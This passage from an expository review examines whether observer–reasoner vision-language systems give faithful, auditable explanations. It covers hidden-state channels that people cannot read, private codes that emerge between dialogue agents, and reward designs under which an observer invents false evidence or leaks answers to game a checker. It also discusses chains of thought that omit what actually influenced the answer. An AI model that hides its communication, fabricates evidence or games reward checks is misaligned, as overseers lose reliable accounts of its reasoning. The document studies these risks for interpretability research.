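Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, a list of 576 numbers. A small trained network converts the three averages into the kind of vectors that the reasoner, Qwen2.5-0.5B, uses for words. The program puts these vectors before the question, and the reasoner answers.

The tests were CLEVR, which has questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, and GQA, which has questions about real photographs. In every row below except the first, the reasoner had the same light fine-tuning. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

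| What the reasoner received | CLEVR | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoner (observer answers alone) | 58.6% | 41.8% |
| Short text reply | 58.3 ± 5.7% | 61.8 ± 1.0% |
| One or two sentences of visual evidence | 69.5% | 58.2% |
| Hidden states | 81.0 ± 7.9% | 65.4 ± 5.4% |

The large gap on CLEVR is between hidden states and replies that averaged one word. Asking the observer for evidence instead of an answer closed about half of that gap. On GQA, the 3.6-point advantage is smaller than the variation between runs. Both models are small, with 256 million and 500 million parameters, and a larger observer would probably write better evidence.

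The hidden-state version also trained 1.3 million extra parameters to convert the observer's states, while the observer that wrote the text replies had no training on the task. A simple classifier trained on the observer's late layers predicted 70.1% of CLEVR answers, compared with 58.6% for the observer itself, so the observer's states held usable information that its replies didn't express. But the observer had already processed the question, so the vectors may have conveyed a better guess at the answer rather than the layout of the scene.

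Builders may adopt such channels for speed, even where accuracy doesn't improve. *Latent-Lens* took 0.78 seconds per answer, compared with 2.14 seconds when the observer had to write a description.

### What would be left to read

If the models exchanged hidden states instead of text, a log could still be complete, but it would contain the question, the answer and 1,728 numbers that no person can interpret. Shahdloo and colleagues acknowledge that such messages are "harder to inspect and audit" than text.

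One response is to send text along with the vectors. In *HyLaT*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to debate text questions using messages made of six vectors followed by a short written conclusion. Their average accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.4% for models trained to write everything out, and they used 72 tokens (vectors or pieces of words) per question instead of 505. But someone who wants an explanation needs the evidence in words, and these messages put only the conclusion in words. In the bakery example, the written conclusion would be that the shop is open, and the evidence about the sign and the lights would be in the vectors.

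*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes a similar compromise in which models use natural language for final answers and justifications, and vectors for messages to one another. Information from the image could then reach the answer without appearing in the written justification, which might mention the sign when the vectors had conveyed something else.

Attempts to decode the vectors have had little success. Mou and colleagues found that their vectors cluster by dataset, so the vectors carry some information about the subject of a question, but the clusters don't show what any one message conveys. The researchers call decoding the vectors an open problem.

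It is easier to test whether the receiving model uses a message. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, replaced the hidden-state message for one problem with the message for another. If $U$ is accuracy, the total effect of communication splits into two parts:

$$
U_{\text{own}}-U_{\text{none}}=(U_{\text{other}}-U_{\text{none}})+(U_{\text{own}}-U_{\text{other}})
$$

On MATH-500, a set of text-only maths problems, the receiver, Qwen3-4B, scored 15.00 points higher with the problem's own message than with none. A message from a different problem still raised accuracy by 8.33 points, so only 6.67 points depended on the right message. An accuracy gain therefore doesn't show how much the receiver learned from what the sender had worked out. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) also replaces messages to test their effect.

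The same swap would work on *Latent-Lens*, using vectors from another photograph. The test could show that the answer depended on the picture of the bakery, but not whether it depended on the sign or the lights. With a written transcript, a tester can change OPEN to CLOSED and leave every other line unchanged.

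## What training for correct answers does to the conversation

A reader can follow a transcript only if its words keep their ordinary meaning, and can rely on it only if its statements are true. Rewarding two models for reaching the right answer together can weaken both conditions, because the models learn whatever messages lead to right answers, even if those messages are false or use words in unusual ways.

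### How IMMO learned to converse

Yang and colleagues trained IMMO in two stages, starting with imitation. They used A-OKVQA, a collection of questions about images in which people had written short rationales for known answers. GPT-3.5 turned each rationale into two questions with two replies. For the bakery, a rationale might be "The sign says OPEN and someone is behind the counter," which would become one question about the sign and one about the counter, each with its reply. Yang and colleagues added 17,000 ordinary questions with single answers and trained the models to reproduce this material.

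These practice dialogues were written backwards. A person who knew the answer gave a reason for it, and GPT-3.5 then made up questions that the reason would answer. Every question therefore gets a useful reply, and two turns are always enough. The reasoner learned what a good explanation looks like, but it got little practice at handling a wrong reply or choosing a question when it doesn't know what the picture contains. The format may also help explain why the trained system stopped improving after two turns, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained version also did best at two turns.

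The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and the training program makes the successful ones more likely. Only one model learned at a time. The program updated the reasoner in odd-numbered epochs and the observer in even-numbered ones, and kept the other model frozen, so that neither would outpace its partner. The reward was

$$
R = r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(M, M_0),\qquad
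r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer exactly matches the correct one}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Here $M$ is the model in training and $M_0$ is the same model at the start of the stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for the same text are, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance counts. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\beta$ but calls the term a penalty, so it has to lower the reward.)

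Neither term measures whether a reply is true. The first depends only on the final answer, and the second on how unusual the text is for the starting model. "It reads OPEN" is an ordinary sentence whether or not there is a sign. The reward also applies to the conversation as a whole. In IMMO's food-web example, the observer's second reply was wrong but the final answer was right. During training, that conversation would have received the full reward, which would have made the wrong reply more likely along with the right one.

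Yang and colleagues say that the observer's objective is to provide correct information, but they didn't measure whether its replies became more or less accurate. They also don't report a result for IMMO after imitation alone, so it is unknown how much of the rise from 74.0% to 84.8% on ScienceQA came from reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

### A false reply that earns the reward

The reward can favour a falsehood, as an invented example shows. Of 100 photographed shops, 90 are open. Fifty have a sign on the door, which the observer reads correctly. The other 50 have no sign, and 45 of them are open. The reasoner always asks, "What does the sign on the door say?" and treats any reading it gets as true. If the observer replies that there is no sign, the reasoner guesses, answering "open" half the time.

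On the 50 photographs without a sign, an observer that truthfully replies "There is no sign" leads to about 25 right answers. An observer that falsely replies "OPEN" every time leads to 45, and each right answer earns the reward. If the observer learns while this reasoner is frozen, training will push it towards inventing signs.

The result is different if the reasoner learns first. It will learn that "open" is usually right when there is no sign, and the truthful observer will then also produce 45 right answers. Both observers earn the same reward, so training favors neither. The truthful reply doesn't earn more reward in either order.

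The penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this down. When a model chooses between a few replies to one question, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

$$
\pi(\text{reply}) \;\propto\; \pi_0(\text{reply})\; e^{\,\bar r(\text{reply})/\beta}
$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting probability of a reply, $\pi$ its probability after training and $\bar r$ its average reward. Suppose the observer starts out inventing a sign 10% of the time. In the example, the invented reply earns 0.9 on average and the truthful one 0.5. With $\beta=1$, the share of invented signs rises only to 14%, but with $\beta=0.1$ it rises to 86%. A strong penalty preserves the observer's earlier habits, so it protects the truth only to the extent that the observer was truthful to begin with.

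True descriptions are usually the most helpful, so training for right answers can also improve perception. In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained one vision-language model to act as both observer and reasoner, in a system called PRCO. The observer reads the question, looks at the image and writes four alternative captions. The reasoner attempts the question eight times from each caption. A caption's reward is the share of those attempts that succeed, provided the caption doesn't give away the answer.

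On WeMath, a test of visual mathematics, perception errors fell by 39.2% after this training, compared with 7.6% after ordinary training on final answers. But GPT-5.1, which sorted the errors by type, examined only the questions the model had answered wrongly, so the count would omit any false caption that led to a right answer.

Miao and colleagues also compared the reward with ratings from GPT-5.5, which could see the images. It rated four captions for each of 200 questions on a scale from erroneous or irrelevant to accurate and comprehensive. When two captions for the same question differed, the one with the higher rating also had the higher reward 73.5% of the time. Random rewards would match the ratings about half the time, so helpfulness is related to quality, but only loosely. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't directly verify every visual statement.

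### Private codes and garbled English

In early work on dialogue between a questioner and an answerer, Das and colleagues saw their two programs develop a private code. The programs worked in a toy world of 64 "images", one for each combination of four shapes, four colours and four styles. The questioner, Q-BOT, had to name two of an image's three attributes, such as its shape and then its colour. Both programs received +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

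When A-BOT had 64 or more symbols, it learned to ignore the question and identify the whole image with a single symbol. Das and colleagues then cut its vocabulary to four symbols and Q-BOT's to three, and allowed two rounds. Two replies from four symbols allow 16 combinations, enough to describe two attributes but not to identify 64 images, so A-BOT had to respond to the questions, and the pair soon solved the task. Q-BOT used a different symbol to ask about each attribute, and the meaning of A-BOT's reply depended on which symbol Q-BOT had used. A log of such a conversation is complete and determines the answer, but nobody can understand it without working out the code.

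Kottur and colleagues, a group that overlapped with this one, studied such invented languages further in 2017. They showed that a language that emerges between two agents may be neither interpretable nor compositional, according to *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* (Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2018). In a compositional language, the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts, as "red square" follows from "red" and "square". If a language isn't compositional, an outsider can't work out what new messages mean from familiar ones.

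For real photographs, Das and colleagues first trained both programs to imitate human conversations in English. They held out about 9,500 of the collection's 68,000 images for testing. They then introduced reinforcement learning gradually. At first, the programs imitated people for nine of the ten rounds and learned from the game's reward only in the last. The number of imitated rounds then fell to zero. By the tenth round, the pair trained with reinforcement learning ranked the correct image more than three percentage points higher among the test images than the pair that had only imitated people.

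To test whether the language was still readable, Das and colleagues showed people ten rounds of dialogue and 16 images and asked which image the programs were discussing. On average, people ranked the correct image 3.70th with dialogues from the imitation-only pair and 2.73rd with dialogues from the pair trained on the game. They concluded that the programs "do not deviate off English". The study shows that people could get information from the dialogues, but not that the sentences were grammatical or that each reply was true, since a few distinctive words are enough to pick out one image in 16.

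The training also changed how A-BOT answered when it was unsure. The imitation-only version often gave safe replies such as "I can't see", while the version trained on the game gave more detailed ones, such as saying that something was probably black but hard to tell. Das and colleagues explain that safe replies earn no reward because they don't help Q-BOT find the image. This incentive is worrying for a model meant to report what it sees, because "I can't tell" is sometimes the only truthful reply.

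Agarwal and colleagues were much less satisfied with the English. They used the same gradual schedule with somewhat different networks, and still found that a pair trained together for too long came to produce ungrammatical and meaningless sentences, even as it got better at the game. In one of their examples, Q-BOT asks, "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" and A-BOT replies, "you couldn't be late teens, his". The researchers think the programs were packing several questions or answers into one line. The two papers' findings may conflict less than they seem to, since garbled dialogue can still help someone find the picture.

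Their remedy is based on the idea that people keep to a common language because they talk to many others. They trained one Q-BOT with three A-BOTs, or three Q-BOTs with one A-BOT, and picked the partners at random for each batch of images, so a code that only one partner understood was of little use. Human judges found the resulting dialogues more relevant and coherent, and the programs did no worse at the game. But training with several partners does not protect against false statements in good English. If every reasoner takes "OPEN" to mean that the shop is open, an observer can mislead all of them with the same reply.

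Das and colleagues also tried to keep A-BOT's replies ordinary by freezing Q-BOT and training A-BOT on human answers and the game at the same time. This version matched human replies better than any other they tested. Unlike the penalty in IMMO's reward, training on human answers gives the model examples of what people said when looking at the picture.

Newer systems start from models with far better English, and some drop the penalty. PRCO sets the penalty's weight to zero to encourage exploration, as does MoCA, the system in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*. The PRCO captions that Miao and colleagues discuss are still easy to follow. One lists the coordinates of the points in a geometry diagram, and another gives the scores from the relevant column of a table. The captions come from four selected cases after 200 training steps, so they are weak evidence about what longer training would do.

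Freezing the reader offers some protection, because the two models can't develop a shared code if the reader can't learn new meanings for words. The writer may still learn odd phrasings that happen to produce the right response. PRCO trains its reader along with its writer. When Miao and colleagues used a frozen reader to score the captions instead, average accuracy fell from 49.63% to 48.22%. This suggests that freezing the reader reduces accuracy only slightly, although they didn't measure whether it made the captions more readable.

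### Rewarding descriptions that are sufficient without the image

Rewarding only the final answer gives a model no separate reward for describing the image well. Two recent systems add one. Each trains a single vision-language model to describe the image before or while it reasons, and tests the description by giving it to a reader that doesn't have the image.

In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) have the model write a description $c$, then its reasoning, then an answer. The program then gives the same model only the question $q$ and the description, and has it answer again. The reward for the description is

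$$
r_{\text{visual}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer from } (c,q) \text{ alone is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

plus a small amount for following the required format. The ordinary answer, which the model gives with the image available, earns its own reward. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests. All the trained versions used the same 47,000 examples.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and description rewards |
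|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5% | 47.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5% | 50.7% | 52.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

The extra reward raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.5 points, but better descriptions may not be the reason. In the loss function as Li and colleagues print it, the description reward applies to the words the model writes in the second pass, when it reads the description, not to the description itself. If their code follows the equation, the reward mainly trains the model to reason from text. The 7B model also improved on some text-only tests, such as MMLU-Pro, where it scored 56.1% with the description reward and 53.4% without.

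Their measure of shortcuts, the Language Shortcut Rate, gives a similar result. It is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly but that another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can't answer correctly from the first model's description. Li and colleagues report that the extra reward lowered the 7B model's average rate from 10.1% to 9.8%. However, the seven results in their table average 8.7% both with and without the reward, so the model gave correct answers with insufficient descriptions about as often either way. For the 3B model, the results average 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it.

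MoCA uses a separate text-only model, Qwen2.5-14B, as what its developers call a "blindfolded" reader. The vision-language model alternates between blocks of perception and blocks of reasoning, and the reader receives the question and all the perception blocks. If $R_O$ is the reward for the final answer and $R_P$ is 1 when the reader gets the right answer, the total is

$$
R=R_O+0.3\,R_P
$$

The program averages the rewards from eight attempts at the same question and subtracts that average from each attempt's reward. If an attempt ended in a wrong answer, the program then adjusts the penalty on its perception blocks. If the reader succeeded, the fault probably lies in the reasoning, so the program reduces the penalty by a fifth. If the reader failed as well, it increases the penalty by a fifth.

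For example, suppose four of eight attempts succeed in both respects and earn 1.3 each, two earn 0.3 each because only the reader succeeds, and two earn nothing. The average is 0.725. An attempt that fails only in its reasoning is 0.425 below average, and its perception blocks get a penalty of 0.34. An attempt that fails in both respects is 0.725 below average, and its perception blocks get a penalty of 0.87.

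These are the results for three tests that require close attention to images (V\*, HRBench and InfoVQA) and two that require more reasoning (MMMU and MathVista):

| Version of the 7B model | V\* | HRBench | InfoVQA | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.4 | 69.2 | 80.7 | 54.3 | 68.2 |
| Answer reward only | 79.7 | 70.1 | 82.3 | 55.3 | 74.4 |
| Both rewards, no adjustment | 83.1 | 72.5 | 84.3 | 54.6 | 74.1 |
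| Full system | 86.6 | 74.2 | 87.0 | 54.8 | 73.8 |

The perception reward helps where small visual details matter and makes almost no difference on MMMU and MathVista, as we would expect if the reward improves perception. But the model has the image when it gives its final answer, so we can't tell from the scores how good the descriptions are or whether the answer depends on them. A corruption test on the perception blocks would check for that dependence.

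To check the reader's verdicts, the developers had three annotators judge whether each of 979 perception texts contained enough information to deduce the correct answer. The reader's verdict matched the majority's in 86.3% of cases. The annotators didn't have the images either, so they couldn't judge whether a text was true. If the text for the bakery describes a sign that reads OPEN, and the correct answer is "yes", they would call the text sufficient even if there is no sign.

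A reader can also answer correctly without using the description. DeepSeek-R1 answered more than half of MMMU's questions correctly with no image or description, so an empty description would often earn the reward with a reader like that. Comparing attempts limits the damage, because if the reader gets a question right whatever the description contains, every attempt gets the same credit for perception, and the model learns nothing from that question about describing pictures.

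### Descriptions that simply state the answer

A description can pass the test without containing any visual evidence. If the description of the bakery is "The answer is yes", a text-only reader will answer "yes" and the description will earn full credit.

If a model always did this, the reader would copy its answer, so the perception reward $R_P$ would equal $R_O$ on every attempt. MoCA's total would then be $1.3\,R_O$, which is the ordinary answer reward on a larger scale, and the program could no longer distinguish poor perception from poor reasoning.

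In MoCA's annotation study, the reader failed on 90 of the 640 texts that people considered sufficient. Stating the answer outright would remove that risk, so training for correct answers encourages it. MoCA's developers also found that when they used a simpler language-model judge for the final answers, the model learned to exploit the judge.

Neither *Vision-SR1* nor *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* describes a check for leaked answers. Vision-SR1's shortcut rate wouldn't detect them, because a description that states the right answer counts as sufficient, so more leaking would make the rate look better. MoCA penalises perception texts longer than about 800 tokens, but a leaked answer takes only a few words.

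In one of MoCA's own examples, a perception block leaks the answer. The question is which of four company logos doesn't appear in a set of slides. The block lists Facebook, Cargo and Manta as present and AWS as missing, then adds that "AWS is the correct answer", which the reader only has to copy. But it is legitimate to observe that AWS is missing, and that observation already settles the question. When a question asks directly about something visible, the evidence and the answer can be the same words, and no rule can completely separate them.

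Miao and colleagues identify this problem and try to prevent it in PRCO by instructing the observer not to give the final answer. Another model reads each caption with the question and sets the caption's reward to zero if it finds the answer there. They say the observer is more likely to put the answer in the caption without this checker. When they removed it, average accuracy over eight tests fell from 49.63% to 48.68%. This is weak evidence that leaking harms accuracy, because WeMath alone accounts for about four-fifths of the total drop and two of the eight scores rose. A better reason to use a checker is that it keeps the captions informative.

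PRCO's reasoner receives only the caption for the first 40 of 200 training steps, then the picture as well. Miao and colleagues found that if it had both from the start, it tended to ignore the caption and work from the picture, and average accuracy was 47.16%. Withholding the picture throughout training gave 47.74%. The reasoner benefits from the image later in training, but readers can then no longer be sure that the captions contain everything it used.

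A leak checker doesn't test for truth either. The reply "The sign reads OPEN" passes even when there is no sign, because it gives evidence and leaves the conclusion to the reasoner. Catching this error requires comparing the reply with the image. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) warns that scoring long, free-form descriptions often leads to "perception reward hacking", and instead uses a checklist of specific questions about the image. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a checker that looks for hallucinated details and lowers the credit only for the words involved. With such a checker, a false reply could lose credit even if the final answer was right.

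*Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding* (2025) combines two checks on the descriptions written by the model in training. One model estimates whether each description is supported by the part of the video it refers to. Another model, the reader, answers the question from the descriptions alone, and the reward depends on whether its answer matches that of the model in training, even if both are wrong. Suppose the model in training misreads the bakery's sign as CLOSED and answers "no". The reader also answers "no", so the description is rewarded for supporting the answer, but the check against the video can still penalise it for being false.

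## Compared with rationales written afterwards and with one model's reasoning trace

A transcript's weaknesses matter less if the alternatives share them. A single vision-language model can also explain its answers to visual questions, either with a post-hoc rationale written after the answer or with a chain of thought written before it. Researchers have tested both kinds of explanation more directly than they have tested transcripts.

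### Rationales written after the answer

Park and colleagues trained their rationale-writing model on VQA-X, a dataset in which people explained why an answer to a question about an image was correct. For the bakery, such an explanation might be "because the sign on the door says OPEN". If $v$ is the image, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer and $w_1,\dots,w_n$ the words of the human explanation, training of this kind lowers the loss

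$$
L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},v,q,a)
$$

The model learns to make the human wording more probable. Researchers usually score the generated rationales in a similar way, by counting the words and phrases each one shares with the human rationales.

Neither the loss nor the score depends on how the model chose its answer. Suppose a program that always says "yes" replaced the answering part of the system. For every open shop that the original system got right, the rationale and its score would stay the same, although the answer would no longer depend on the sign. Judging rationales by their likeness to human text therefore rewards plausibility. The people who wrote the explanations knew why "yes" was the right answer for the picture, but not why a model would give it.

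To compare how a model answers with how it explains, Parcalabescu and Frank measured how much each part of the input influenced the two outputs. An input part is a piece of text or a patch of the image. Its Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ is the average change in the probability of output word $t$ when the tester adds part $j$ to different selections of the other parts. They scaled these values and averaged them over the $T$ words of the output:

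$$
c_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i|\phi_i^t|}
$$

CC-SHAP, the self-consistency score, compares how much each part of the input contributed to the model's answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions. It is 1 if the model used the input in the same proportions both times, 0 if the lists are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The contributions also give the text's share of the total influence, and the image accounts for the rest.

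The table shows results for four models on 100 questions from a standard visual question answering dataset.

| Model | Text's share: answer | Text's share: rationale | Text's share: chain of thought | CC-SHAP: rationale | CC-SHAP: chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
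| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% | 0.43 | 0.34 |

In all four models, the image influenced the explanation more than the answer. In LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, it accounted for 3% of the influence on the answer and 31% on the rationale. Someone reading that rationale might think the model had based its answer on the image, when it had mostly used the image to justify the answer.

Writing the explanation before the answer didn't help by this measure. CC-SHAP was slightly lower for chains of thought than for rationales in three of the four models. On VALSE, a multiple-choice test of whether a caption fits an image, the average scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.12 for rationales and from −0.07 to 0.11 for chains of thought.

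The comparison has two weaknesses. BakLLaVA answered 72% of the questions in the table correctly without a chain of thought and only 31% with one, so the chains were not its best reasoning. CC-SHAP may also give a faithful chain a low score. A model could use the image to write "The sign reads OPEN" and then answer from that sentence. Its use of the image would differ between the two stages, but the chain would still be an accurate record. An observer and reasoner pair works this way by design, so a low score would be weak evidence that its transcript is unfaithful.

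The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, scored highest. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves say that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because it doesn't examine a model's internals in depth.

### What chains of thought leave out

Text-only studies often add a hint to the question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises several such studies. One found that reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, but it tested only hints in which the user suggests an answer. In another, on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Whether a chain of thought mentions a hint therefore depends heavily on the type of hint.

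*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a user suggests that the bakery is closed, and the model then writes that no customers are visible and answers "no". The suggestion may have led the model to mention the lack of customers, and that observation may have led to the answer. The chain would then be incomplete, but the answer would still depend on it.

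Editing the chain tests that dependence more directly. Parcalabescu and Frank did this for three of their models, and their results show how easily such a test can mislead. They report the share of answers that each test counts as self-consistent. Converted into the share of answers that changed, the averages on VALSE are:

| Edit to the chain of thought | BakLLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna |
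|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 36% | 45% | 51% |
| Mistake added | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Part replaced with filler | 37% | 43% | 52% |
| Paraphrased | 37% | 43% | 52% |

If the models' answers depend on what the chain means, paraphrasing it should change few of them. Here, paraphrasing changed almost as many answers as adding a mistake did. The answers were sensitive to any edit, so the results for mistakes alone would have looked like evidence that the models used the chain's content.

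The tests worked even less well with open-ended questions, because almost any edit changed the wording of the answer. As a result, the models scored 100% on the tests where a changed answer counts as a success and 0% on the paraphrase test, where it counts as a failure. Anyone who edits transcripts should therefore use questions with fixed options and include a paraphrased reply as a control.

### Cues in the picture and cues in the question

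In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) extended the hint test to images. They gave twelve vision-language models 100 questions about which of two objects, such as a pillow and a desk, was closer to the camera. A coloured box marked each object. Each question had two versions, one with a cue favouring the right answer and one with a cue favouring the wrong answer.

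Three kinds of cue were in the text: a written hint, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The other three were in the image: a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left-right arrangement. The researchers measured each cue's effect as

$$
\text{Accuracy gap}=\text{Accuracy}(\text{cue favours the right answer})-\text{Accuracy}(\text{cue favours the wrong answer})
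$$

They examined the chains only where the gap was statistically significant. They calculated how often a model acknowledged a cue from the questions it got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 classified each chain as relying on the cue, mentioning it but setting it aside, or never mentioning it. Only chains that relied on the cue counted as acknowledging it, because the cue had apparently changed the answer.

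Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, acknowledged cues much more often than the other models. The rate for the others, including those trained to imitate written reasoning, was effectively zero. The reinforcement-trained models still acknowledged visual cues less often than textual ones, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the left-right arrangement. The paper plots these rates but doesn't list them.

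It does list how often the twelve models acknowledged relying on a misleading cue in two sets of ordinary photographs. In Waterbirds, a model has to say whether a bird is a water bird or a land bird, and the background can mislead it. In CelebA, it has to say whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and gender can mislead it because more of the blond celebrities are women. The models acknowledged relying on the background in 41% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. Eleven never acknowledged relying on gender, and the twelfth did so in 1% of cases, although many reasoning chains mentioned the person's gender.

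Part of this difference may be due to how strongly the cues affected the answers. The accuracy gap was between 7 and 64 points on Waterbirds but never more than 10 on CelebA, and a model that doesn't rely on gender has nothing to acknowledge. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 70% acknowledgment rate on Waterbirds despite having the smallest gap there, 7 points, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a rate of zero on CelebA with a 10-point gap.

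A photograph's background and a thick box are both visual cues, so the results don't show that models fail to report visual influences in general. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models acknowledge a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. Using water to classify a bird is reasonable, but using gender to judge hair colour is not. If they are right, chains tend to include the influences that make an answer look well founded and leave out others, which makes the chains more plausible and less faithful.

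Some chains support the right answer and then switch to the one that the cue favours. In one example, the model writes that a refrigerator looks smaller and more distant than a door, and then concludes that the refrigerator is closer. These reversals were more common when the cue was misleading, so they could help a reader detect a hidden influence. They were less common with visual cues, which were also rarely acknowledged.

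### Acknowledging a cue and still following it

A reasoning chain may name the misleading cue and still end in the wrong answer. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked models for the colour of a polygon and added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong option. In 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had got right without a cue, it chose the endorsed answer 44 times when the marks were added. Its explanation mentioned no cue in 40 of those 44 cases.

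When they added a text hint that endorsed the same wrong option, the number of errors rose to 49, but only six of the explanations mentioned neither cue. By a simple count of acknowledgments, the model disclosed its influences more often, but 35 of the 49 explanations named only the text hint, three named only the marks and five named both. The study can't rule out that the marks went unmentioned because the model didn't recognize them as marks.

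Asking for evidence and acknowledgment before the answer didn't reliably help either. On 40 matched polygon scenes, it reduced silent errors from six to none, but 39 answers were wrong with or without the request. With the request, errors rose in seven of twelve combinations of model and task, fell in three and stayed the same in two. The samples are small and the researchers chose their main comparison after the fact, but the 50-scene case still shows that acknowledgment and resistance can move in opposite directions.

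In a strict two-model system, a mark in the photograph can affect the final answer only by changing one of the vision model's replies. The transcript would contain the changed reply, and a reader with the photograph could check it. But the transcript probably wouldn't mention the mark, because the vision model usually gives no reasons. This follows from how the two models are connected, and none of these studies tested it.

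### Models that zoom in

Some newer models include pieces of the image in their reasoning. They write some text, request an enlarged crop of the image, and continue once they receive it. These crops look like good evidence of what the model relied on. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they are, using two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner.

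To corrupt the text, they had GPT-4o insert one mistake that supported a wrong option, and repeat it consistently wherever the subject came up. To corrupt the visual part, they replaced each crop with a crop from elsewhere in the image. The area shared by the old and new regions had to be less than a tenth of the area they covered together. They kept the text fixed when changing the crops and the crops fixed when changing the text. Each effect is the resulting change in accuracy:

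$$
\text{Effect}=\text{Accuracy}(\text{after the edit})-\text{Accuracy}(\text{before the edit})
$$

The first two columns of numbers below show these effects on V\* Bench, a set of 191 questions about small objects in high-resolution photographs. The last row shows a model that Liu and colleagues trained.

| Model | Text corrupted | Crops replaced | Relevance of crops | Sufficiency of crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
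| DeepEyes | −13.09 points | −1.05 points | 50.00% | 59.41% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 points | −1.64 points | 26.23% | 40.98% |
| Liu and colleagues' model | −17.80 points | −3.66 points | 61.26% | 75.92% |

Corrupting the text reduced DeepEyes' correct answers by a net 25, while replacing the crops reduced them by two. Replacing the crops had no statistically significant effect for DeepEyes or Pixel-Reasoner. The pattern was similar on HR-Bench, which uses even larger images. On its 8K version, replacing DeepEyes' crops raised accuracy by 0.12 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore their visual evidence.

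### Was it wrong to ignore the crops?

The two edits aren't equivalent, because the corrupted text gives the model a specific wrong answer, for example that a green cart is black, while a crop from the wrong place only shows it a different part of the same scene, perhaps a patch of pavement. The model may be able to detect that the cart isn't in the crop. The text also stays the same when the crop changes, so if it already includes the fact that the cart is green, the model can answer from that.

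The model also still has the full image. If the crop shows only pavement, it makes sense to use the full image instead, and a model that did this would score exactly as DeepEyes did. The small effect of the crops is therefore consistent with a model that ignores visual evidence, but also with one that uses better visual evidence from the full image.

The models that Lyu and colleagues tested also kept the whole image, yet on everyday scenes they adopted the false statement planted in their reasoning nearly half the time. So having the image doesn't reliably lead models to correct false text. The models were still processing the image, and in most comparisons the amount of attention their internal layers gave it did not clearly differ between the cases where they adopted the false statement and those where they recovered. But their written reasoning almost never questioned the statement.

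These results make it less likely that DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner carefully checked each crop against the full picture. They don't rule it out, because they come from different models and concern false sentences rather than misplaced crops.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the crops with random noise and, on V\* Bench, masked the relevant object within the crop. Each edit lowered DeepEyes's score by only 0.52 points. Noise can't mislead a model about the scene, so the small drop is good evidence that the answers seldom depended on the crop. It doesn't show whether they depended on the full image, the text or prior knowledge. A better test would also remove the full image once the model has its crop. If accuracy then depended strongly on having the right crop, that would show the model could use crops but hadn't needed them in the earlier tests.

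The reason matters less to a person using the crop as an explanation. If replacing the crop with random noise would have left the answer unchanged, the answer didn't depend on the crop, even if the crop shows the right object. Under a text bottleneck, a reasoner that ignores a reply can use only other replies and prior knowledge, because it has no access to the picture.

### Relevance, sufficiency and a reward for good crops

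The other two columns in the table describe the crops themselves. For relevance, GPT-4o receives the question, the crops and the model's answer, and judges whether the crops support everything the answer claims. For sufficiency, it receives only the question and the crops, with their positions in the image, and tries to answer. It may reply that it doesn't know. If $V$ is the set of crops and $A$ the model's answer, then

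$$
\text{Relevance}(V,A)=\mathbf{1}[\text{judge finds that } V \text{ supports } A],\qquad
\text{Sufficiency}(V)=\mathbf{1}[\text{judge answers correctly from } V]
$$

GPT-4o made each judgement five times, and the majority verdict counted. On V\* Bench, its verdicts matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time on both measures.

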